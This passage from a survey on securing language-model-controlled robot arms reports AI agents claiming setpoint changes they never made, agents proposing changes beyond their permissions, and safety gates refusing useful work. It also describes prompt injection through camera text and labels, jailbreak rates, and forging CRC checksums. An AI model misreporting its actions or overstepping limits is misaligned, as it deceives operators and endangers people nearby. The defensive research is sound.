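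Structured logs also save time. In a simulated incident, the team searched a plain text log for the relevant guardrail check and got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct one. The team wrote the queries itself, so a real investigator might have less success.

Cases 2 and 3 leave less evidence because there are no old and new values to compare. The log would hold the planner's input and an ordinary-looking movement command, and the investigator would have to judge whether the command was reasonable. In case 4, an intruder who edits the policy file directly can bypass the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder's gateway in an attested TEE, which would make it harder for tool calls to bypass the gateway, but they have not built this.

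### After the first movement

Recording an action takes very little time, about 48 microseconds per event in Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system. But the recorder treats a change of the speed limit to 900 mm/s the same as a change to 200, and people usually examine a log later. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) specifies public logs of website certificates and deliberately leaves the checking until later, so that nobody has to wait for it before connecting. At the packing bench, the arm can use the new limit in its next movement and could hurt someone before anyone reads the entry.

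The log is more useful for limiting what happens next. In the three-record example, the arm had the wrong limit from 14:32 to 16:05. If an engineer had seen record 2 at 14:40, they could have restored the 200 mm/s limit 85 minutes earlier. If the log also included the label's text, the engineer could take the label down and check whether other arms had read it.

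## Signed authority and independent checks on commands

An authorization gate can stop a change to the packing arm's speed limit before it happens, whereas a log helps only afterward. The gate sits between the planner and the robot and checks deterministically whether a command is within what an authorized person approved.

Attestation can establish integrity, meaning that the arm runs the approved program with the approved settings. Authorization is separate and means that someone entitled to approve a particular command or change has done so. In case 1, nobody entitled to set the speed limit has agreed to 900 mm/s.

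Authorization and safety are also separate properties of a command. The engineer signed the 400 mm/s limit before someone moved the bench closer, so the limit is authorized but now dangerous. If a printed label causes the planner to pack an order for the wrong customer, the arm can do it slowly and gently even though nobody authorized the task.

### Sensible changes that nobody approved

A planner may exceed its authority even when nobody is attacking it. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The setpoints controlled temperature and humidity, so the risk to people was small. Every command had to pass through one piece of code, which checked that the run allowed changes to that setpoint, that the new value was within range, that no person had recently made a change, and that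 the agent was not changing values too far or too fast. The code then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command.

In 14 runs, 61 commands reached this code and it refused 25. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that the agents were not allowed to change in that run. Eleven of the fifteen were for the chilled water. The agents had a good engineering reason for these, because the plant's guidance recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. The refusal rate would probably be lower in normal use, because Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change.

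In at least four runs, the agents also reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes during that time, four of them with values it had supposedly read back. A person who approves a change should therefore approve the exact command the machine will receive, not the planner's description of it.

### From a request to a signed mission

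*AuthGuard-R*, published in September by Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava, applies this idea to robots and adds signatures. In their main example, a hospital robot has to take a medicine package to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a notice that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103, so the planner changes the route. Every movement is safe, but the operator never approved the new destination.

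Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking and define it as:

X · S · (1 − A) = 1

X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, S is 1 if a safety check accepts every step, and A is 1 if the mission authorizes every step. The trip to Station 103 gives X · S · (1 − A) = 1 · 1 · (1 − 0) = 1, which means the robot can carry it out and every step passes the safety check, but the mission does not authorize every step. A safety check alone therefore cannot catch such a plan.

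AuthGuard-R works as follows:

1. The operator makes a request in ordinary language. Software, which may include a language model, turns it into a structured mission. This names the robot and lists the allowed actions, objects, regions and numerical limits, any conditions that must hold, and an expiry time.
2. Fixed rules check the fields. If one is missing or ambiguous, such as "the office" in a building with several, the software asks the operator to clarify.
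3. The operator confirms the mission. The software adds a version number and a nonce, then signs a hash of the whole mission with the operator's key.
4. The planner proposes actions, using the request and whatever it sees or hears.
5. A program called the normalizer converts each proposal into a standard form that gives the action, object, start, destination, numerical values and tool. It must reject an unknown object and not substitute the nearest match.
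6. The authorization gate checks the signature and compares each field with the mission. A single mismatch is enough for rejection.
7. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

A mission for the packing arm might allow it to move juice bottles from one shelf to one box until 17:00 and limit it to 250 mm/s while the scanner reports a person. The gate would then reject the full-speed command in case 2, whatever anyone had told the planner.

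If the gate fails or receives an incomplete action, the robot does not proceed with the mission. That could be dangerous if the robot's arm is pressing on somebody, so Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or releasing dangerous force.

### Source labels, approvals and replay

The notice about Station 103 fails because AuthGuard-R tracks where each value came from. A source label records how a value entered the system, not whether it is true, and the policy sets out what each source may do:

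| Source | Permitted effect |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Creates or changes ordinary mission fields |
| Authorized supervisor | Approves exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensors | Update the robot's state, such as its position |
| Camera text, nearby speech and retrieved documents | Supply observations only |
| The planner | Proposes actions only |

The labels apply to individual fields, so the gate can treat a signed destination and an untrusted notice differently even when both appear in the same prompt. The labels also make the robots somewhat less convenient to direct. Speech near the robot counts only as an observation, so the packing arm's operator could no longer change the job just by talking. If Station 101 really had closed, the hospital would have to sign a new mission.

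Developers of software agents are using similar methods. *AIRGuard* (2026) records who granted each permission and treats the record as invalid if the supposed issuer is a web page or a tool's output. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives agents signed tokens that expire and allow only a set number of calls.

AuthGuard-R can also require more approvals for riskier actions. One operator may be enough for an ordinary movement, while entering a restricted area takes an operator and a supervisor. Disabling a safety interlock may require approval from a set number of people in a larger group. Raising a speed limit near people would presumably fall under the strictest approval rules.

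A registry prevents replay by recording which missions are active, completed, revoked or expired. Someone who copies yesterday's signed mission cannot run it again, because the registry lists it as completed. This works only if nobody can restore an old copy of the registry, so the robot needs a counter that cannot go backwards, like the TPM counter in AMORT-V1. Each mission also names one robot, because a command that is harmless on a small machine could be dangerous on a stronger one.

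The gate adds every decision to a hash-chained log, with the source labels and a reason such as "object out of scope". An investigator could see that the rejected destination came from camera text.

### The trials

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorized but physically safe actions by hand, including replayed missions, missing approvals and a mission meant for another robot. All eleven went through with no defence, and also with only the safety gate. The two gates together blocked all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions.

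Next, they gave two language models a legitimate mission and a conflicting instruction from an untrusted source, such as camera text or a transcript. They tried six kinds of deviation, ten times each. The conflicting instruction came either from a fixed template or from a second copy of the model, which revised the instruction after seeing the planner's reply.

| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the deviation | Gate rejected |
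|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed template | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed template | 50 of 60 (83.3%) | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 (60.0%) | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 (45.4%) | 109 of 109 |

The models differed in how many attacks worked and which ones. With fixed templates, Haiku swapped the approved object for another in all ten attempts but complied with only one other attack. Qwen followed every attempt in five of the six categories. Neither model ever switched on a tool that the mission had not granted. Adaptive attacks worked less well on Qwen than fixed ones, perhaps because a model this small is not very good at writing them.

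The gate's perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the gate compares a proposed object or destination with the signed one and never interprets the persuasive text. The text therefore can't affect the comparison, and the trials mainly show that the code follows the design.

An early run exposed a limit of the design when a badly written policy caused the only failure during development. The robot should have been allowed to return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the policy omitted that condition. The planner proposed an unauthorized return, and the gate accepted it. After the team added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

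Each of these trials ended with a decision about a symbolic action, and no robot moved. Chepuri and Srivastava leave tests in a simulator and on a ROS 2 robot, and a comparison with other defences, to future work. The seven legitimate actions are also too few to estimate how often the gate would obstruct normal work.

### What the signature guarantees

The paper includes proofs, but only some of the protection comes from cryptography:

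| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Nobody can alter or invent a signed mission | The signature scheme, the hash function and a secret key |
| Nobody can change old log entries unnoticed | The hash function and a copy of the last hash kept elsewhere |
| A finished mission cannot run again | A registry that nobody can roll back |
| Every accepted action is within the mission | A correct normalizer and correct checking code |
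| The action has the expected effect in the room | Correct perception |
| The mission permits only what the operator intended | A well-written policy and a careful operator |

If the software locates the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate can approve an action in the wrong room with a valid signature. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge this, and their proofs assume that the robot's state and the checking code are correct.

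The prototype signs missions with Ed25519. Valsorda suspects that elliptic curves of about the size Ed25519 uses are weak, so an attacker may be able to forge missions. The paper lists ML-DSA as an alternative, though its signatures are longer.

### Checking plans against safety rules

An authorized mission can still be dangerous, so AuthGuard-R needs a safety gate alongside it. RoboGuard and SafeGate are two candidates that check whether a plan or command is safe, but not who had the right to give it.

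*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard. A designer gives it general rules, such as not harming people. A second language model reads the rules and the robot's map and writes specific restrictions in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. If the map shows a person in region 2, the restriction might be never to drive into region 2. This model never sees the user's request, so nobody can use the request to jailbreak it. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against the restrictions and replaces the plan if it breaks them.

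In simulation, RoboPAIR's jailbreaks produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, the attacks worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the written restrictions. But a language model writes those restrictions, and the remaining failures came from restrictions it missed. In some tests, it had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

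SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, examines each command before planning starts. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person served. SafeGate tries to match each hazard with a human-written template. Fixed rules then reject the command if it has a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, defer it if a critical fact is missing or no template fits, and otherwise authorize it. Authorization here means only that the command seems safe enough to carry out.

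Each accepted command comes with a contract that lists conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that require an immediate halt. Software checks the plan against the contract in advance and again at every step. After a violation, it refuses all further actions, so nothing the planner outputs can override the halt.

On the team's benchmark, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o alone also accepted no unsafe commands, but only 51.8% of the safe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe commands. SafeGate was weaker on ambiguous commands, asking for clarification on only 28.3% of them. The same team wrote the first templates and the benchmark, which concentrates on dangerous or incomplete commands, not jailbreaks. SafeGate's first stage reads the user's words, so an adversary who chooses them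 carefully may be able to get unsafe commands accepted.

RoboGuard's failure rate ranges from 2.3% in its own team's simulation to 39% here. It also missed most of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' household benchmark. The tests differ in several ways, but RoboGuard does best when its rules fit the hazards. A plant should test a safety gate on its own tasks before relying on a published failure rate.

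### Gates around the newest planners

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or small models, but in *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested planners released this autumn. In their system, the planner has no standing permission to move the robot. A gate must approve the task, another must approve each action, and a third checks again just before the gripper opens or pours something. Each gate is a fast "decision model" that computes a safety score from the camera images, and the robot proceeds only if the score exceeds a threshold.

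In simulation, the gates and a shared safety policy reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful runs from 11.2% to zero. Its rate of safely completed tasks rose slightly, and runs took 1.7% longer. The weaker GPT-6 Luna's rate of harmful runs fell from 61.2% to 12.7%. On a real arm, four of the five planners caused no harm with the gates on, but each had only 13 runs. A planner that does harm in one run out of ten would still cause no harm in 13 runs about a quarter of the time.

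The newer planners also resisted planted instructions well. Apart from those on GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, Zhu and colleagues saw only one attack succeed, when GPT-6.1 Sol followed text on a tablet screen and lifted a knife instead of the ketchup. A facility that uses a leading model would therefore probably need its authorization gate much less often than the trials with Qwen suggest. However, the gates in LEASH are models that judge what they see rather than check a signature. They can recognise that a phone should not go into water, but they have no signed record of which customer's order the operator approved.

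### Broad missions and hurried signatures

A gate enforces whatever the operator signed. If a mission lets the arm move anything on the bench at up to 1,000 mm/s until Friday, an adversary could misuse the arm in many ways without exceeding those limits. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend granting only the permissions one task needs and highlighting risky ones before the operator signs.

Experience with software agents suggests that people will not keep reviewing each command for long. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" settings silently widen what the system trusts. A signed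 mission requires fewer prompts because it covers a whole task, but each signature then authorizes more actions.

An adversary may also try to deceive the person who signs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes attacks that could wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. AuthGuard-R may be vulnerable to such deception because a language model may draft the mission. If that model also reads the camera image, a printed label could influence the draft that the operator signs.

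One published response is to design better approval screens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests four designs on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Two of the screens show the same facts, one arranged by time and the other by cumulative consequences. An engineer at the packing bench would probably find it easier to refuse a request that reads "the arm will pass people at 3.6 times the approved speed" than one that reads "update policy file". Requiring a second signature also helps, provided the second person reads the request.

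### When the robot is wrong about its surroundings

All these gates depend on how the robot perceives its surroundings. If the camera software labels drain cleaner as juice, AuthGuard-R compares "juice" with "juice" and accepts the action. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would make RoboGuard fail, and say that perception needs its own safeguards.

A gate is more effective when the software has flagged a bad reading. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model planning for a group of robots in simulation. When a coordinate arrived corrupted and flagged, a planner without enforcement guessed a position from the surrounding text and sent a rover there. Checking commands just before they went to the robots eliminated such false dispatches. This works for missing or flagged values, but detecting a false yet plausible reading would still require a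 second sensor.

### Useful work refused

Safety gates often refuse too much. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) gave robots 97 instructions, most of which mixed harmless requests with one dangerous one. The safety gate RoboGuard handled only 16.5% correctly, and 9.3% still ended in harm. One instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote a rule against switching the oven off, so the dangerous plan passed.

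RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones and plans the rest. It checks the plan against each relevant rule separately, then combines the results. It correctly handled 83.5% of instructions that mixed safe and harmful parts, with no successful attacks, and completed all 40 of a separate set of safe instructions. The test used GPT-4o and mixed instructions written by the team itself, so attacks may succeed under other conditions. Still, for a packing arm, refusing only the harmful part seems clearly better than abandoning a whole order because of one bottle.

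RuleGraph does not solve the problem of people standing nearby. In LEASH's tests on a real arm, none of the four strongest planners safely completed a task that involved moving a cleaver around a hand or passing someone a small knife, and many did not start. Refusing to hand over a knife is understandable, but a robot that hesitates this much whenever someone is close would be of little use at a packing bench.

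Signed missions cause a different kind of refusal. An operator who asks the arm to "clear some space for the big order" would first have to approve a list of objects and places. Chepuri and Srivastava allow a mission to include alternatives, such as several acceptable boxes. This helps with foreseeable variations, but each added alternative broadens the mission.

### Cases 1 and 3

In case 1, an authorization gate would reject the planner's request to raise the limit to 900 mm/s, because no mission for packing juice permits it. Linux's signature check covers the whole file, but a gate that checks individual fields could let the planner change the tray size while still requiring the safety engineer's signature to change the speed limit. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a similarly restricted programming assistant, which can write and compile code for an industrial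 controller but needs an engineer's explicit confirmation to install it.

This protection requires the planner's settings tool to go through the gate. If the tool can write to the policy file directly, a gate on movement commands will not detect the change. Case 1 is also untested. AuthGuard-R's trials included commands with excessive values but no stored limits, and Joo and Kim used real setpoints without an adversary.

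In case 3, the outcome depends on who asked for the drain cleaner. If the planner took the instruction from a printed label and the robot recognises the bottle, the authorization gate rejects the action because the mission lists only juice. If the operator requested the drain cleaner and signed the mission, the authorization gate accepts the action, and only a safety gate can block it. SafeGate's hazard analysis includes the delivery of harmful substances, so it has a reasonable chance of detecting the danger.

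If a shouted warning makes the planner wait, neither kind of gate can restart the arm, because a gate can only accept or reject the planner's commands and the planner issues none while it waits. Chepuri and Srivastava list false warnings among the possible attacks but did not include them in their trials.

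## What industrial control systems use today

Factories already check whether anyone has changed a robot's safety settings, usually with a safety checksum, a short code computed from the settings. If the packing arm shows the same code today as when the safety engineer approved its settings, they are probably unchanged. TPMs and remote attestation are harder to introduce because many machines are too old to support them, and changing a certified machine's software can mean testing the machine again.

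### Safety checksums from four makers

Universal Robots displays a checksum of the safety configuration in the top right corner of the robot's screen. Its *PolyScope Manual* (2019), written for an older generation of controllers, describes the checksum as a shorthand for the configuration in use and says that tapping it brings up the settings. The company wants installers to write manuals that tell operators to confirm the robot's safety settings before approaching it, for example by looking at the checksum. Checking the checksum works only if the operator knows the correct one and remembers to look. The safety system cuts power to the motors when the arm exceeds a safety limit, but a change in the checksum triggers no automatic response.

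The robot also compares its own copies of the settings. Universal Robots' *C203 PolyScope detected a mismatch* describes an error that appears when the safety parameters on the screen differ from those that are running. The suggested remedies are to check the software version, reload the installation file or restart the robot. The comparison helps when the copies differ by accident. However, if someone with the safety password applies a limit of 900 mm/s in the normal way, the copies match and no error appears.

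*BEHCO Checksum Utility*, a Universal Robots listing, describes an add-on that lets external hardware monitor the checksum, so a person doesn't have to read it. The vendor says manufacturers that use safety-certified programmable logic controllers (safety PLCs) usually monitor checksums already.

ABB offers a more complete procedure for its SafeMove option. In ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), one checksum covers the entire installation. Engineers can also put parts of the configuration into as many as ten protected groups, each with its own checksum. The procedure goes roughly like this:

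1. An engineer prepares the configuration on a PC, and the software produces a report that includes the checksum.
2. A technician loads the configuration and tests each function. For a speed limit, a test program moves the tool slightly faster than the limit, and the safety controller must react. At the packing bench, the test could use 260 mm/s.
3. The technician compares the checksum in the report with the one on the robot's handheld panel, signs the report and marks the configuration as validated.
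4. The person responsible for safety marks it as locked. If someone runs the robot in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration, a warning appears.
5. During production, a safety PLC can read the checksums and compare them with the values that an engineer has programmed into it. A change to a protected group also creates an entry in the event log.

The last step looks a lot like remote attestation, with the safety PLC as the verifier and the programmed checksums as reference values. The plant's program determines the response to a mismatch, which could include stopping the arm. But the PLC gets the checksum from a variable in RAPID, the language of ABB's robot programs, rather than from a signed report with a nonce. An intruder who controlled the software that passes on the checksum might be able to send the expected value.

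A matching checksum also doesn't prove that the limits are active. ABB's service mode switches off all safety supervision so a technician can move the robot freely. The controller allows this only in manual mode and shows it in the status bar, but the stored settings presumably stay the same.

*Flexi Compact* (2020) describes four checksums in a safety controller made by SICK, a German sensor and controller manufacturer. The first covers the safety configuration, the second the standard configuration, and the third both together. The fourth is a saved copy of the first, made when someone last verified the safety configuration. If somebody later changes a safety setting, the first checksum no longer matches the saved copy, and the configuration no longer counts as verified.

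SICK adds that devices connected to the controller may need separate verification. At the packing bench, for example, the laser scanner triggers the lower speed limit. If somebody shrank the area it monitors, the arm would slow down too late, but the safety controller's checksum would still match.

MiR, which makes mobile robots for factories and warehouses, provides separate checksums for the scanners. MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists five expected values for the MiR250 robot, one for its safety PLC and two for each of its two scanners. MiR's pallet jack has three scanners and so has seven values. To check them, a technician connects to the robot's network and reads the current values with SICK's software. A value that differs from the listed one means somebody has modified the original configuration. A plant that has adjusted the scanners for its own floor therefore needs to keep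 its own list of expected values.

None of these checksums would help much against tampering by instruction. In case 1, the planner raises the limit in a policy file on the main computer. The safety controller still has its limit of 1,000 mm/s, so its checksum stays the same. The safety settings don't change in cases 2 and 3 either. In case 4, the checksum can reveal an intruder's changes to the safety controller, but not an edited policy file. If the plant installed the scanner and moved the 250 mm/s limit into the safety controller, the checksum would cover that limit. More importantly, the planner could no longer change it.

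### Four bytes against an adversary

SICK's and MiR's checksums are both 4 bytes long, so each can have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values. If a fault scrambles the settings, the chance that the damaged version still has the right checksum is about one in 4.3 billion, provided that the method spreads its values evenly. That is more than enough to catch errors from faulty memory or a technician's typing mistake.

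A short checksum is much weaker against an adversary, who can choose the change. Suppose a settings file contains text that has no effect on the robot's movement. Someone who raised the speed limit could vary that text until the file's checksum matched the old one. This would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or 72 minutes at a million attempts per second. The same search against SHA-256 would take more than 10⁶³ years.

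For some checksums, the adversary doesn't even need to search. A common type is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which ABB uses for the programs in its safety PLCs. A CRC treats the data as a very long polynomial M(x), whose coefficients are the bits of the file, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed polynomial G(x):

CRC = M(x) · xⁿ mod G(x)

Here *n* is the length of the checksum in bits. With a suitable G(x), a 32-bit CRC detects every error confined to a stretch of 32 bits or fewer. A cryptographic hash has no such guarantee, although the chance that it misses an error is negligible. But a CRC has no secret key, and adding a multiple of G(x) to the data leaves the remainder unchanged, so an adversary can calculate a change that the CRC will miss.

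A longer checksum would solve only part of the problem, because an intruder who controls the software that reports it may still be able to send an old checksum. A TPM's signed quote makes this harder.

The safety checksum covers the safety controller's settings, which the TPM in the main computer usually does not record. A plant that replaced its checksums with measured boot could therefore lose its only evidence about the speed limit, even though it would gain good evidence about the operating system.

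### TPMs and secure boot in products on sale

Some industrial computers, such as the Revolution Pi 4, already have a TPM, but a controller can have one without using it for attestation. Attestation also requires the start-up software to record measurements, the plant to run a verifier, and someone to maintain the reference values.

Robot makers have concentrated on other protections. Universal Robots lists passwords, a log of configuration changes, a firewall and a digital certificate among the security layers in its PolyScope X software. Recent versions also keep the robot's web ports closed until an administrator opens them. These measures make a break-in less likely, but they do not provide evidence of what software the robot is running. The list does not include measured boot or remote attestation, although the company may use protections it does not advertise.

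PLCs are technically difficult to cover. *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024) reviews 133 papers on PLC security, which contain 119 attack methods and 70 defence methods. It describes PLCs as opaque and varied, each with several pieces of firmware. CODESYS, a program that lets general-purpose hardware work as a PLC, supports about a thousand types of device from more than 500 manufacturers. A verifier for a mixed plant might need reference values for many of these combinations.

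Timing also makes attestation difficult. A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs, and each cycle should take the same time. López-Morales and colleagues explain that a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode if a cycle takes too long. Attestation software that uses too much processor time could therefore stop the machine.

### A trial at a brewery

*Enhancing industrial cybersecurity via IoT device-trusted remote attestation framework* (Salman and Budiyanto, 2026) describes a test of attestation on an industrial network at a Heineken brewery in Indonesia. The test used Rockwell PLCs, industrial switches, a firewall and edge devices (small computers near the machines) with TPMs. Each device's attestation report includes a hash of its firmware. If the report does not match the approved values, the firewall moves the device to a quarantine zone, where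 it cannot reach the PLCs.

A check took 250 ms on average over 300 trials, and the firewall isolated a failed device within another 150 ms. The PLCs' cycle time increased by only 1.1%, which suggests that the watchdog would rarely be a problem. The load on the edge devices was heavier, at 62% of processor capacity during attestation, or 39% with less frequent checks. In a test with 200 simulated devices, the average check time rose only to 278 ms.

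The system caught every altered device in the team's controlled tests. A check takes 250 ms, but the delay between tampering and detection also depends on how often checks run. With one check an hour, an altered device could run for almost an hour before the verifier detected it.

Frequent checks can also disconnect healthy devices. Salman and Budiyanto report that less than 2% of checks on healthy devices failed by mistake, but the firewall automatically quarantines any device that fails. At a rate of 2%, hourly checks would cut off each healthy device about once every two days. The packing line would stop far too often if its main computer were cut off at that rate, so a plant would want a much lower error rate or a second check before the quarantine.

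The study probably provides little evidence about the PLCs' own programs and setpoints. Its design assumes that every component has a TPM, but the description of the test equipment mentions TPMs only in the edge devices. Budiyanto works for the brewery, which paid for the project, and the full data are not public. Even so, the trial used real industrial equipment, so it is better evidence about factories than a simulation.

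### Checking a device before it joins the network

Attestation may be easiest to introduce during onboarding, when a plant accepts a new device onto its network and gives it credentials. *Leveraging BRSKI to Protect the Hardware Supply Chain of Operational Technology* (2025) examines a protocol for establishing trust between a new device and its operator. The device arrives with a certificate from its manufacturer, and a voucher signed by the manufacturer identifies the owner it should accept. The plant then knows which device it has received, but somebody could have changed its software in transit.

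*Enhancing Industrial Device Onboarding Using Remote Attestation* (Trykoz, Leander and colleagues, 2026) proposes also checking a device's software before the device joins. The design uses the roles that Birkholz and colleagues defined for remote attestation, and the reference implementation adds the attestation exchange to the OPC UA standard. The team also analysed the design with the STRIDE checklist. Leander works at ABB, which may help the idea reach products. In September the team presented the work at a conference on computer safety under the title *Remote Attestation for Secure Industrial Device Onboarding*.

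OPC UA seems a sensible choice because some PLCs already support it and, according to López-Morales and colleagues, engineers can add support to older ones. However, adding OPC UA doesn't give an old PLC a TPM, so the PLC may be able to send attestation messages but have no trustworthy measurements to put in them.

At the packing bench, a check during onboarding could catch a replacement computer with altered firmware before it controlled the arm. To catch the planner raising a speed limit a month later, the plant would have to repeat the check and include the policy file in the measurements.

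The onboarding system is a prototype, as are AMORT-V1, which keeps signed records of attestation reports, and TAT, which attests an arm's movement. The brewery's system is closer to normal use, but its study did not involve a language model. The experiments on language-controlled arms with Blindfold and LEASH tested attacks and safety gates, not attestation. A plant that wanted to combine attestation with a language-controlled robot would therefore need to do a lot of its own testing.

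### Old machines and certified settings

The first PLC appeared in 1968, and industrial controllers often stay in service for decades. Salman and Budiyanto identify old devices without TPMs as an obstacle and suggest software-based attestation instead, though they acknowledge it gives weaker guarantees.

New equipment will eventually have the same problem. A controller a plant buys in 2026 could still be running in 2046, so its signature scheme has to last 20 years or be replaceable. Someone also has to supply new reference values for every update over that time, even if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

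According to ABB's checklist for safety PLC programs, even copying and pasting or exporting and importing in the engineering software can change the program's CRC. If this happens after validation, the plant has to test every part of the safety application again, on the finished machine with its sensors and motors. This retesting makes sense for safety, but it discourages security updates. Putting attestation software inside a safety controller would probably also require certifying the controller again.

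ABB does not require new validation when a plant restores the SafeMove configuration from a backup, because the restored settings are identical to the ones the technician tested. This makes recovery from an attack quick, but it also allows rollback to outdated settings. For example, a backup made before someone moved the bench could restore a 400 mm/s limit with a genuine checksum. A safety PLC that checks for the current checksum would detect the change, but a technician who only looks for the word "validated" might miss it.

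A software update can change how an arm behaves even when its limits stay the same. Universal Robots built a speed tolerance of 150 mm/s into its older controllers, so an arm with a limit of 250 mm/s would normally move at no more than 100 mm/s. The company warns that an update may change the tolerances, so the plant should record the software version alongside the checksum.

Plants also rely on physical security. ABB's *Checklist for configuration and wiring* calls for organisational measures to prevent unintended changes to the safety processor's firmware, such as limiting access to its cabinet. A locked cabinet is cheap and needs no reference values, but it protects less against someone who comes in over the network, and not at all against a printed label in front of the camera.

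### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law is about to demand more. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 as Regulation 2023/1230, sets 20 January 2027 as the date on which it replaces the older Machinery Directive. Its Annex III contains a new section on protection against corruption, which includes four requirements that matter here:

- connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation;
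- the manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption;
- the machine must be able to show, at any time, which software it needs to operate safely;
- the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

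The second requirement applies to the 250 mm/s limit wherever the installer has stored it, because the safety of people at the bench depends on it. A simple CRC would protect the limit against accidental corruption but hardly against intentional changes. The Regulation does not prescribe TPMs, cryptographic hashes or remote attestation, so manufacturers can choose their own methods, and they will probably disagree about what "adequately" means.

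Under the fourth requirement, the machine would have to record the planner's change to the policy file in case 1. The text does not require a tamper-evident log, but a record that an intruder can erase would be poor evidence.

A separate section goes further by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions as part of their risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. A robot arm whose planner can raise the arm's speed limit near people would be very hard to reconcile with this rule. Manufacturers must also enable a five-year log of interventions and safety software versions.

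Case 2 is less clear because nobody corrupts the prompt, so the section on corruption offers little protection. But after so many published jailbreaks, hostile instructions surely count as foreseeable malicious attempts, and a limit that exists only in the prompt does not reliably withstand them. This is an interpretation, and courts and authorities have not yet applied the new rules to a language-controlled robot.

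The Regulation covers machines that manufacturers put on the market from the starting date, so plants need not replace older ones. It also covers substantial modifications, including digital ones. Adding a language interface to an old arm could therefore bring it under the Regulation if the change creates a hazard that requires modifying the arm's safety control system.

### IEC 62443 on start-up and audit records

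IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-2, published in 2019, sets out what individual components must be able to do. Its four security levels range from protection against casual or accidental misuse (level 1) to protection against adversaries with sophisticated methods and extensive resources (level 4).

At every level, an embedded device such as a PLC must check the integrity of the firmware, software and configuration data it needs for start-up before using them. From level 2 upwards, it must also check their authenticity, using a root of trust from the supplier. This amounts to secure boot. A PLC can meet the requirement without remote attestation, because it does not have to prove its state to another machine. The requirement also may not cover a robot's speed limit, if the computer can start without reading the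 file that contains the limit.

Components must also be able to produce audit records of security events, including configuration changes. Each record must include a time, source, category, type, identifier and result. The standard does not require the old and new values in these records, so the OPC UA audit events described earlier would be more useful to an investigator.

From level 2 up, components must protect these records against unauthorized changes and deletion. Only level 4 requires the ability to write them to write-once media. Hash chains and signed checkpoints would be a cheaper way to make changes detectable, but plant operators who want them have to request them separately.

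The choice of security level depends on who might attack. Attackers can now get much of the skill they need from AI models, so even a small packing plant should probably choose a higher level than it would have a few years ago.

### Official advice on language models in control systems

Standards for industrial control systems assume mostly conventional software. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and networks that control physical processes. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They give unreliability as the reason, including the models' tendency to make up plausible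 but false information. The advice is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it applies equally well to a packing plant.

The agencies expect language models mainly in a company's office and business systems, and simpler predictive models closer to the machines. A language-controlled robot doesn't fit this pattern, because its planner directly affects what a machine does. For such systems, the agencies recommend limiting how much AI actively controls them without a human in the loop, for safety and because models may respond too slowly. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

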